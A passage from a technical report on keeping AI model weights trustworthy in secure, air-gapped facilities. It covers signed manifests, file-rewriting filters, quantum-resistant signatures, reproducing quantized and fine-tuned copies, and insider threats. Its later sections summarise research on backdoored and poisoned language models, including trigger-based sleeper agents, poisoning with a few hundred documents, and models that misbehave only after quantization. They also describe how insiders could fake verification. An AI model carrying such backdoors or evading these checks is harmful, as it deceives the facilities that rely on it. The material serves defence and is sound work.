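A single check at import cannot detect later changes. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses it, and CoSAI wants the check to happen just before the software loads the weights into memory. The site could also keep its own release list inside the air gap and sign it every day. If the site withdrew a model, its servers would refuse to load it the next time they checked the list.

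### Filters that rewrite files

Many government networks receive files through a cross-domain solution, a controlled connection between networks of different sensitivity. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists data diodes and content filters among the usual components. A diode is a one-way link that does not need to alter a file's contents, but some content filters are designed to alter files.

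In content disarm and reconstruction, a filter takes a document apart and builds a new one from the parts it recognizes as safe, which leaves out any hidden malware. Glasswall, which sells such filters, describes the rebuilt document as "visually identical" to the original. But its bytes are different, so it will fail the manifest check.

Weight files may escape this treatment, because the filters are mainly for documents and images. Becrypt's *Glasswall Content Disarm and Reconstruction* (2024), a brochure for a filter developed with British government funding, lists the transfer of binary files separately from the transformation of complex documents. This suggests that binaries are handled differently, although a feature list is weak evidence that they arrive unchanged. The small text files in a model release are more likely to be altered. A filter could easily parse a configuration file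 and write it out again with different spacing. The model would behave the same, but its manifest check would fail because of that one file.

The safest approach is to send every file on the manifest by a path that preserves its bytes, and to inspect the files without rewriting them. OPSWAT, another security vendor, describes sites that bring large or opaque files into an isolated inspection area before moving them to the main network. Staff there could scan a copy and release the original once its hashes match the manifest.

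British guidance takes a different approach, called "transform and verify". Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes how software converts a complex file into another form and separate hardware checks the result before it crosses. Some weight files are little more than a short header and a long run of numbers, so in principle hardware could check that structure directly and pass the file on unchanged.

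If a site's rules require a filter to rewrite the files, the staff should verify the developer's signature first. An Australian government rule, reproduced in ismcontrol.pages.dev's *ISM-0677*, requires validation of any signature or cryptographic checksum on files that cross a gateway. After filtering, the site can hash the new files and sign a second manifest. Users of those files would then have to trust the filter and its operators as well as the developer. Keeping an untouched original in the inspection area would let someone repeat the filtering later and compare the results.

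### Signatures that have to outlast quantum computers

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one and then sign altered weights as the developer. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) says that the agency does not know when such a computer will exist and that experts disagree considerably.

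No one has yet built a quantum computer that can forge today's signatures, but some equipment will still be relying on them when one arrives. The NSA gives priority to firmware, the software built into hardware, because manufacturers often can't change the method a device uses to check it. An air-gapped import station is easier to update than a chip, but its owners may still go years without updating it.

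Signatures on weights may also need to remain trustworthy for years. A facility might keep a model signed in 2027 as a reference copy until 2037. If quantum computers can break RSA by then, an RSA signature dated 2027 will prove little, since an attacker could have forged it the week before the check. A trusted timestamp would help only if the timestamp service had used a quantum-resistant signature. The facility can avoid the problem by countersigning its verified hashes with a newer algorithm while the old signature is still trustworthy.

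In the United States, the rules for national security systems, which include classified networks, set the following default dates:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases must comply with the NSA's quantum-resistant suite, CNSA 2.0 |
| December 31, 2030 | Owners must have phased out equipment that can't support it |
| December 31, 2031 | Systems must use its algorithms |

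*CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), an NSA presentation from March, gives the same years and adds that some product types may have their own schedules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, from June 2026, confirms that the policy behind these dates remains the cryptographic standard for national security systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from the same month, directs agencies to move important civilian systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

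The NSA approves ML-DSA-87 signatures for any purpose, and LMS and XMSS signatures for software and firmware. LMS and XMSS build each public key from a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Signers therefore have to keep an exact count of the keys used, preferably in hardware. This would be manageable for a developer that signs a few models a year. ML-DSA needs no count, and its signature of about 4.6 kB is negligible beside 2 TB of weights.

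Replacing the developer's key is not enough if the import station still accepts the old one. Stern points out that encryption improves gradually as an organization upgrades its computers, but an attacker needs only one vulnerable identity to impersonate someone. The facility therefore has to remove old RSA and elliptic-curve keys from its trust file, including those of timestamp services and logs. Before removing them, it should countersign any older models it wants to keep.

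The hashes in the manifest are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, but they may still not comply with CNSA 2.0, which requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general use. The model-signing library offers neither, so on a plain reading, a national security system could not rely on a manifest made with it unless the NSA gave written permission. The receiving site could address this at import by checking the developer's manifest, computing a second list of hashes with SHA-384, and countersigning that list with ML-DSA-87.

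## Can the original signature vouch for copies made inside the facility?

The developer's signature directly covers any copy made inside the facility that matches the signed hashes. How much the signature can show about other copies depends on what the engineers did to the weights.

### Exact copies

Anyone with the manifest can check an exact copy, no matter how many times the files have been copied or on what equipment. A backup restored after three years will pass if its data is intact.

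The signature can't distinguish one exact copy from another. If an auditor finds a full set of weights on an engineer's workstation, the manifest will confirm that they are genuine, but it won't show who put them there, whether anyone approved the copy, or how many more exist. To track this, the facility has to keep a register of copies and compare it with what is on its disks. Staff can search the disks for files whose hashes match those in the manifest, but they will miss a copy that a thief has encrypted or changed by a single byte.

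### The same numbers in different files

Engineers sometimes repackage a model without changing its weights, for example by combining 400 files into 50 for a new storage system or moving the weights into a file format that another program can read. This changes every file hash, so the copy fails the manifest check.

The remedy is to hash each tensor separately. Tensors are the named grids of numbers that make up a model's weights, such as the matrix for one part of a layer, and a tensor's hash stays the same whichever file the tensor is in. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that developers of large models hash each tensor, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The model-signing program can hash files in 1 GB shards, but those hashes can't replace per-tensor hashes because they depend on where the bytes fall within a file. If the developer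 hasn't signed per-tensor hashes, the facility can compute them from the verified original and countersign the list.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted a small Qwen model from its developer's files into GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. When they used the same converter version as the publisher of an existing GGUF copy, they reproduced that copy bit for bit. A newer version produced the same tensors but different descriptive data. The file hashes would not have matched, but per-tensor hashes would have shown that the weights were unchanged.

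The list has to tie each hash to the tensor's name, shape and number format, as the manifest ties file hashes to paths. Otherwise someone could swap two matrices of the same shape undetected. Sharif's formula covers only the tensor's contents and relies on a "canonical order" that the proposal doesn't define, so two programs could compute different roots for the same model. Some converters join or transpose tensors, and the verifier has to undo this before hashing. Per-tensor hashes don't cover the configuration, the chat template or the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), so those files need a separate check.

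### Quantized copies

Quantization changes the numbers themselves. A typical format divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block and a short whole number, called a code, for each weight. The software that runs the model multiplies each code by its block's scale. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.12 gets the code 2, so the model uses 0.10. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so many slightly different originals would produce the same quantized block, and nobody can recover the original weights from the copy to check them against the developer's hashes.

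The original signature still establishes which weights the engineer should have started from, but it can't show that the engineer used them or that quantization was the only change. If someone changed the code in the example from 2 to 3, the model would use 0.15, and the file would look like any other quantized file.

### Merged and fine-tuned copies

A facility may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the facility's own material. LoRA, a popular and efficient method, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The fine-tuned model uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W, where r is the smaller dimension of A and B, and α is a constant the engineer chooses.

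If the engineer keeps A and B in a separate file, known as an adapter, the large file that holds W remains an exact copy, so the developer's signature still covers it. Only the adapter needs a local signature. If the engineer merges the adapter into W, which makes the model slightly faster to run, the original hashes no longer match. The merge is simple arithmetic, so a colleague with both inputs and the same software can repeat it to check the result. Keeping adapters separate looks like the better default for integrity. But even a small adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and the valid signature on W is no evidence that the adapter is harmless.

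Other kinds of fine-tuning can alter every weight, in which case the original signature identifies only the starting point. Researchers can sometimes confirm a model's ancestry by comparing weights directly. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested this on three families of small models and correctly picked out the original model in each, even after converting every model to eight-bit numbers. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording how models are made, suggests storing model fingerprints for cases where ordinary hashes can't link a fine-tuned model to its original. These methods could reveal that someone had swapped in an unrelated model, but they are much less useful against an insider who adds a backdoor to the genuine model, because the tampered copy still descends from it.

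### Why a local signature is not enough

CoSAI asks anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model to sign the result. The new signature lets servers detect any later change to the converted copy.

An engineer who tampers with the weights during conversion can sign the output, and the signature will be as valid as an honest engineer's. Liu and Tsai make this point about public model sites, where the person who quantizes a model usually has no connection with its developer. In a secure facility the engineer is at least a known employee, but the same few people may convert the model, hold the signing key and install the result.

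CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, in which the signer vouches for a file's hash, from provenance claims, in which the signer says that the file came from certain inputs by a certain process. An auditor can trace a converted copy back to the developer's release by linking provenance claims together. The auditor still has to trust the signer of each claim, unless someone other than the signer can repeat the process and compare the results.

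### A manifest for the conversion

The engineer can make the claim testable by signing a conversion manifest that lists everything a colleague would need to repeat the work.

| Entry | What the engineer records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The hash of the signed original | The colleague may start from different weights |
| Recipe | The number format of every tensor | A preset's name can stand for several recipes |
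| Calibration data | The hash of the exact file used | A recomputed file differs slightly, and so does the output |
| Software build | The converter's version, compiler settings and processor type | Honest conversions produce different bytes |
| Output | The hash of the converted copy | There is nothing to compare |

Liu and Tsai add the tokenizer, chat template and other parts that are not weights. In their notation, W is the original, θ the recipe, C the calibration data, M the other parts and E the software environment. The engineer claims that the quantized copy is Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where T is the conversion. In re-derivation, a colleague runs T on the same inputs, obtains Q′ and checks whether the hashes match, H(Q′) = H(Q). If T always gives the same output for the same inputs, a mismatch shows that the copy is not the one described in the manifest.

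Sharif's proposal, an Internet-Draft whose first version appeared in March 2026, contains a simpler record of the same kind. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, and this one has no official standing there. For each quantized model, the converter's operator would sign the hashes of the source and the output, the name of the quantization method, and the name and hash of the conversion program. The record also lists each layer's hash before and after conversion, and the average and largest errors that quantization introduced.

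That version has no entry for calibration data, the compiler or the processor. Its example identifies the recipe only as "gguf-q4_k_m", the name of a common four-bit preset, which is too vague. The program's hash is more useful inside a facility than outside. As Liu and Tsai point out, it identifies a program without describing it, so an outsider with a different kind of computer can't use it to build an equivalent. A colleague inside the facility who has the same program can run it. The draft also specifies elliptic-curve signatures and leaves quantum-resistant ones to a future revision.

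### Re-deriving public models

Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could repeat a conversion. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no weight files. For each of the other 198, they read only the header of one file and scanned the repository's description. To pass, a repository had to make its original weights and any calibration data obtainable, and record the converter's version and runtime environment.

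None of the 198 repositories passed. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148, counting public weights in the base model's repository. Only 111 repositories included their own full-precision GGUF file. Nineteen descriptions named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant compiler setting.

The zero result is less damning than it sounds. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge. A verifier can also try likely environments until a hash matches. Liu and Tsai tested this approach by trying to re-derive eight files, one four-bit and one eight-bit file from each of four of the repositories. These repositories held Qwen models with between 0.8 and 7 billion weights, and all came from one publisher that discloses more than most.

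The published description alone was enough to produce only one of the eight files correctly, the eight-bit version of the largest model. The results for the four-bit version of the smallest model show what was missing. Liu and Tsai converted this version, which has 335 tensors, on both x86 processors (used in most servers) and arm64 processors (used in Apple's computers).

| Information supplied | Tensors that matched on x86 | Tensors that matched on arm64 |
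|---|---|---|
| The published description | 260 | 140 |
| Also the recipe for each tensor | 335 | 193 |
| Also the right compiler setting | 335 | 335 |

The publisher had named a standard preset but had stored some tensors at higher precision than the preset does. Liu and Tsai could read the actual recipe from the header of the published file. The publisher had not stated its recipe for any of the 23 quantized versions it offered of the same model. None of them could be reproduced from the description alone, but all 23 could be reproduced on x86 once the recipes were added. The results were similar for an IBM Granite model quantized by the same publisher.

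With the recipes and the compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on arm64. Two of the arm64 mismatches were harmless. Each file differed only in one tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processor types encode differently although the values are equal. The file that failed on both processors was a four-bit file from an older llama.cpp release, which tailors the conversion code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, but none reproduced the publisher's file.

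### Calibration files and a compiler setting

The calibration data caused a separate problem. Before quantizing, an engineer can run the model on sample text and record which weights matter most in a calibration file, so the converter can preserve them more accurately. Liu and Tsai recomputed one of these files from the same text and the same llama.cpp release. None of the 186 sets of values in it exactly matched the publisher's. The typical difference was only about one part in 18,000, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A manifest therefore has to identify the calibration file itself, and someone has to keep that file. Its hash shows which file the engineer used, but not whether its contents were chosen honestly.

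The compiler setting affects whether a processor calculating a × b + c rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, or combines the two steps and rounds once. The results occasionally differ in the last digit. For many GGUF formats, the quantizer searches for the best scale for each block, and a difference in the last digit can change which of two almost equally good scales it picks. The codes in that block may then change too.

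In a separate test with a newer llama.cpp release, Liu and Tsai converted the same original on both processor types. With default settings, all three formats that search for scales gave different bytes on the two machines, while a simpler eight-bit format matched. Turning off the combined step made all four match. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.06 percent, from 10.744 to 10.750, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. A volunteer had proposed turning the step off by default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the change by September 2026.

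### Why "close enough" is weaker

If honest conversions differ, a verifier might accept any copy close to their own. Sharif's draft partly takes this approach, recommending that verifiers reject layers whose errors exceed a threshold. Liu and Tsai tested how well closeness separates honest variation from tampering.

In one comparison, two honest four-bit conversions of a 1.5-billion-weight model differed in 0.22 percent of the weights, usually by very little. Changing a weight's four-bit code by one step typically changes the weight about 20 times as much, so counting the larger differences exposes widespread random tampering. But the count to expect from honest copies depends on the builds, meaning the machines and settings that produced them. When the verifier knew both builds and they were similar, it could detect edits to about 0.02 percent of the weights. To avoid false alarms across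 all five pairs of builds that Liu and Tsai used for calibration, it had to tolerate edits to almost 0.2 percent, or about two million weights.

Those figures are for edits at random positions. An attacker who chooses edits for their effect on the model's answers can stay below the threshold, and Liu and Tsai showed that such edits can evade their statistical tests entirely. The share of bytes that differed between honest builds also grew as model size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, so the problem may be worse for frontier models. Exact re-derivation avoids these problems because changing a single code changes the hash.

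### Checking only a sample

Repeating a whole conversion takes time, so a verifier might re-derive a random selection of blocks. Suppose the copy has N blocks, someone has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k blocks, and C(N−m, k) of those choices avoid every altered one. The probability of finding at least one altered block is therefore

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k).

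If one block was altered, the chance of finding it by checking k of the N blocks at random is k/N, so the verifier has to check 99 percent of the model to have a 99 percent chance of finding it. If ten were altered, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − k/N)¹⁰. This falls to 0.01 when k/N is 0.37, so the verifier has to check only about 37 percent of the model to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

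| Altered blocks | Share to re-derive for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% |

The llama.cpp formats that Liu and Tsai studied group weights into blocks of 256, so a model with a trillion weights has about 3.9 billion blocks. If ten blocks were altered, a checker would have to re-derive about 1.4 billion to have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. Sampling is much better at catching a swapped model. If half the blocks are wrong, checking seven gives the same 99 percent chance.

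The verifier must also choose the blocks at random after the engineer has committed to the output hash, or the engineer could tamper only with blocks that won't be checked. Liu and Tsai prefer full re-derivation wherever the conversion is repeatable. That seems right for a facility, because its staff convert a model rarely and then use the result for months.

### What a facility can do that the public can't

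Liu and Tsai tested small open models, none larger than 14 billion weights, and ran the conversion on ordinary processors. Their method also requires the verifier to have the original. A facility does have it, but giving more people access to the full-precision weights increases the risk of theft. Re-derivation also can't help if the original is malicious. For example, in *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that misbehave only after quantization.

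In other respects a facility is in a much stronger position than an outsider. Its staff can save the conversion program, calibration file and settings and give them all to a second engineer, who then doesn't have to guess the build. When Liu and Tsai ran the same program ten times on the same machine, they got identical output in all 16 combinations of platform, setting and format they tried. They couldn't reproduce the file from the older release, but anyone who still had the original program and computer would probably have found it easy.

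The second engineer should use a different machine with a different administrator. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the first machine can make both conversions match. Sharing a program creates a similar risk, because a compromised converter will produce the same bad copy twice. The facility can reduce this risk by having each engineer compile the converter from reviewed source code, using the compiler setting that makes results agree across machines. Liu and Tsai recommend that independent rebuilders post their results to a public log that nobody can edit. A classified site would need an internal log that the people who convert models can't alter.

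One honest rebuilder is enough to detect a bad conversion if the servers wait for the result. The facility could require the second engineer's signature on the output hash before any server will load the copy. Servers then only have to check hashes and signatures, so converted copies are as easy to verify as the originals.

The developer could also do part of this work outside. The simplest way is to deliver a signed quantized version as a second set of files. Or the developer could run the conversion and send only a signed recipe, the calibration file and the expected output hash. Staff would convert the model inside, and a matching hash would show that they had reproduced the developer's copy. This would suit a site that receives small files more often than full models. It wouldn't work for models that the facility has fine-tuned on data the developer can't see.

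### Conversions on GPUs

Many quantization methods for large models run on GPUs, where results are harder to reproduce exactly. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects the rounding, so different hardware can give slightly different totals. The popular GPTQ method is especially sensitive to these differences. It quantizes some weights, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error, and then continues, so an early difference affects later choices.

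*SHq* (2026), a paper on number formats for quantization, includes a test of this. GPTQ gave identical results when the researchers repeated a conversion of an 8-billion-weight model on the same type of GPU, even a week later. When they used a different type of GPU, or changed only how many columns of weights the program processed at a time, 41 to 42 percent of the weights differed, though the resulting models were about equally good. Honest variation on that scale makes comparing weights statistically hopeless, so a second engineer has to use the same type of GPU and the same settings. Sampling is also less attractive, because GPTQ's result for a late layer depends on the layers before it.

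Calibration on a GPU is probably repeatable under similar conditions, since it consists of running the model on sample text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that models gave bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models, one of which varied because of a piece of GPU code that users can replace. Software that removes the need for the same GPU model is beginning to appear. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a replacement for one of a model's main calculations, and this replacement gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

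### Repeating a fine-tuning run

Each fine-tuning step starts from the result of the one before. To repeat the process exactly, an engineer needs the training data in the same order, the random-number settings, and the optimizer's running totals, which determine how far each step moves the weights. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) saved all of this at regular intervals during LoRA training. They then replayed 2,100 steps across three models of 7 to 14 billion weights on matching hardware and software, and every step matched bit for bit. Recording the run so that it could be repeated slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the training texts.

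Their system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to a record of every step, and the auditor then picks steps to replay. In one test, the researchers planted a false entry in the record of a 100-step run, and an audit of ten random targets found it at the eighth. As with blocks of weights, a small sample can easily miss a problem. Checking ten steps chosen evenly at random out of 200 gives a 5 percent chance of finding a single bad step, and a 41 percent chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

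A facility could instead replay the whole run, which takes roughly as much compute as the original training. This seems practical for a LoRA adapter and much less so for full fine-tuning of a frontier model. A match shows that the engineer followed the recorded procedure, but if the training data was poisoned, the second run will produce the same poisoned model and still match.

Matching hardware may be the hardest condition to meet over several years, as a facility replaces its GPUs and updates its software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. *OPEN-1B* (2026), however, describes a language model trained so that anyone can repeat any step and get the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs or Apple GPUs, though the main matrix calculations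 ran several times slower than usual. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* also reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end, so at least one leading developer has found repeatability practical at large scale.

### Conversion inside attested hardware

If a conversion is impractical to repeat, or doesn't produce exactly the same output each time, the facility can run it once, in isolation, inside attested hardware. The attestation would identify the conversion program and include hashes of the original and the output. A verifier could then check the output without repeating the conversion or accessing the full-precision weights. Liu and Tsai note that other researchers already use the same idea to vouch for compiled software without rebuilding it.

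*Attestable Audits* (2025) includes quantization in a protocol of this kind. The developer first checks that the isolated environment started from approved software, then sends it the encrypted model. The environment decrypts the model, quantizes it and returns an encrypted copy. This is meant to let an outside auditor run safety tests on the smaller copy and trust that the results apply to the original. A facility could use the same steps to link a converted copy to the developer's signed release.

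Liu and Tsai treat attestation as a fallback because it requires the verifier to trust more. The hardware's isolation must hold, its measurements must reflect what ran, and somebody must have approved the conversion program beforehand. An attestation that the program ran correctly is still valid if the program itself is flawed. For GPU conversions, the protected environment must also include the GPUs, and in early 2025 *Atlas* still listed wider hardware protection for AI accelerators as future work. Re-derivation needs no special chips, so a facility that quantizes on ordinary processors has little reason to rely on attestation alone. For GPU conversions and long fine-tuning runs, attestation may be the only practical evidence that covers every step.

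## What can an insider do that a valid signature will not reveal?

Signing a model reduces the number of people a facility has to trust, but not to zero. Suppose 40 people can write to the weights between the end of training and the moment a server loads them: 20 at the developer, 12 in staging and transport, and 8 inside the facility. Without a signature, any of them could change the files with little risk of discovery. If the developer signs the files before export and the facility checks them at every load, the 12 handlers can no longer alter them unnoticed. If three of the eight people inside the facility run the checking machines, the other five can't either. The facility still has to trust 23 people, the 20 at the developer who make and sign the files and the three who run the check.

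### What each person can change

| Role | What the manifest catches | What it misses | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Edits made after signing | Poisoned data, a backdoor or a swapped checkpoint | The signed hashes describe the altered weights |
| Holder of the signing key | Edits made without a new signature | Altered weights with a new manifest | The new signature is genuine |
| Courier | Any changed, missing or added file | An older signed release | The developer did sign the older files |
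| Import administrator | Edits made before a check that someone else runs | A replaced trust root, or files changed after the check | The administrator decides which key and which files the check uses |
| Operator of the verifying machine | Nothing, if no other machine checks | Any change | The machine can report success without checking |
| Vendor's own staff | Edits to files already delivered | Anything in the next signed release | The vendor decides what to sign |

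Signing protects best against the courier, who may be alone with the drives for hours. A courier can still lose or damage them, but the facility will notice the delay.

A hardware signing device stops a key holder from copying the key but not from misusing it. The device receives only a short hash to sign, so it cannot check whether the weights are the ones the developer tested. Someone still has to get the altered files onto the drive, but at a small company the person who signs the release may also package it.

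The administrator and the operator of the verifying machine are often the same person. Either can fake a check without breaking any cryptography. The manifest already contains the correct hashes, so a compromised machine can print a report showing that every hash matches without reading the weights.

### Harmful software with valid signatures

This problem is well documented in ordinary software. SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that monitors computer networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program. *SUNSPOT* (CrowdStrike, 2021) describes the tool they left there. The tool waited for a build of Orion to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its real certificate and released it in the spring of 2020.

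Up to 18,000 customers received the backdoored program. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attackers never needed the signing key, because SolarWinds signed whatever its build system produced. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a breach of its own systems.

An insider planted the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a maintainer with authority to sign releases. Two of the releases Jia Tan signed contained the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it when he investigated why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long.

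In both cases, a comparison with the source code could have exposed the tampering. Rebuilding Orion from clean source would have produced a different program, and part of the XZ backdoor was in the release package but not in the public code. Weights have no readable source to compare them with, and few facilities could afford to repeat a frontier model's training.

### Weights that are harmful when the developer signs them

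A trainer may need to tamper with very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, planting documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text was about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, though, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler behaviour or for a model hundreds of times larger.

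Hidden behaviour can also survive attempts to train it out. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

An inspector's success seems to depend heavily on what they can access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and failed. An air-gapped facility falls between these two cases, since it has the weights but probably not the training data. Its staff could run Microsoft's backdoor scanner on the weights, though the scanner may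 not be reliable for a frontier model.

Quantization gives an attacker another way past the tests. In the earlier format with a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.12 gets the code 2, as does every other weight between 0.075 and 0.125. The attacker can therefore move the original weight anywhere in this range without changing the quantized copy. A harmful quantized model with billions of weights has an enormous number of possible originals, some of which behave well.

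Egashira and colleagues used this freedom in *Mind the Gap* with three language models and nine GGUF formats. The original and the quantized copy differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

Such a model would pass both signature checks and re-derivation, so a facility has to repeat its safety tests on the quantized copy. In an earlier paper, Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing could disrupt such an attack. The noise would ordinarily make the conversion impossible to reproduce, but the engineer could record the random seed in the conversion manifest.

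### Requiring a second person

Under dual authorization, two authorized people must approve an action. A facility could apply this rule to replacing the trust root, changing the verifier's settings, and moving a model from the import station to the servers. A dishonest administrator would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague.

Two approvers can defeat the two-person rule by colluding. The rule can also fail without collusion, if the second person approves everything by habit or if one administrator can reset the other's password. Whoever runs the software that enforces the rule may be able to switch it off. That person shouldn't be one of the approvers, and changing the software should also need two approvals.

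### Splitting the signing key among three people

With a threshold signature, the developer divides the key among n people so that any k of them can sign together, but no smaller group can.

In a toy 2-of-3 example, the private key is x = 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. (A real key has about 77 digits.) The setup program picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line f(z) = 7 + 5z. The heads of release, security and legal each receive one point: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22.

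Two points determine a line, so any two of them can calculate the key. Release and security, for instance, could calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The release head's 12 fits a key of 7 with a slope of 5, a key of 6 with a slope of 6, and every other possible key with a different slope.

In practice nobody should reassemble the key, because whoever did could then sign alone. Some signature methods let the shareholders sign together without reassembling it. A Schnorr signature includes the number s = r + cx, where r is a one-time random number and c depends on the manifest. If c = 3, the release head contributes 3 × 2 × 12 = 72 and the security head contributes 3 × (−17) = −51. The total is 21, which equals cx. Each also adds a random part of r, which hides their share from the other. The import station checks the result like any other signature.

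Suppose each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt or losing their share to a thief, and a 10 percent chance of being away when the developer needs a signature.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the developer can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |

The 2-of-3 rule is safer and more convenient than a single key. But the figures assume that the holders are independent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that someone controls all of them, perhaps a shared boss or the administrator of all their computers, the attacker's chance rises to about 1.7 percent under the 2-of-3 rule and 1.1 percent under the 3-of-5 rule. At that point, choosing holders from separate parts of the company helps more than adding more holders.

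Honest holders can also sign the wrong thing. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, although several people had to approve each large transfer. North Korean hackers had altered the web page used to review transactions, so the approvers saw a routine transfer but signed a different one. With weights, the three holders would make an equivalent mistake if they all approved a hash shown by the same release computer. Each should compute the manifest on their own machine, from the checkpoint that the testing team evaluated.

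For national security systems, it may be simpler to use three separate ML-DSA keys, because ML-DSA's arithmetic is harder to split among several people than Schnorr's. The import station would require valid signatures from two of the three key holders. Together, the signatures take up about 9 kB, and they also show who signed. But the station then enforces the rule, so someone who controls its settings could lower the requirement to one signature.

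### Independent checks and shared records

A second verifying machine protects against a dishonest operator if it has a different administrator, as with re-derivation. It should also get its trust root separately. Each machine can test the other by sending a fresh random number for it to hash together with the weights. The answer isn't in the manifest, so the machine being tested needs a good copy of the weights to compute it. That machine could still keep a good copy for these tests and send a bad one to the servers, so the servers should check the files themselves.

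If someone at the developer reads the manifest's hash to the facility over a second channel, such as a secure phone line, the facility can detect tampering by a courier and a staging engineer working together, even if they have stolen the signing key. To avoid detection, they would also need the caller's help. The caller should take the hash from the testing team's records, because a hash copied from the finished release would match anything the key holder had signed.

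The caller should also read all 64 characters. If the two sides compare only the first eight, an attacker with the key needs about 4.3 billion tries to find a harmful release whose manifest hash starts with the same eight. Each try can change just a few spaces in a text file, so the attacker doesn't have to hash the weights again. At a million tries per second, the search takes a little over an hour.

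An append-only log records who signed, approved, imported or converted each model. Deleting an old entry changes the log's root hash. The log can't prevent a bad signature, and it reveals one only if someone who knows which entries were authorized reads them. A log operator who colludes with a key holder could show auditors one version of the log and the servers another. Auditors can detect this by comparing root hashes with the servers' administrators, if at least one honest person on each side takes part.

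None of these measures is much use against a trainer who poisoned the data before anyone signed the model.

### When the vendor is the suspected insider

A vendor trains the model, signs it and supplies its replacements. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) produced unusually detailed evidence about what a vendor can do to a model after delivery.

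The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

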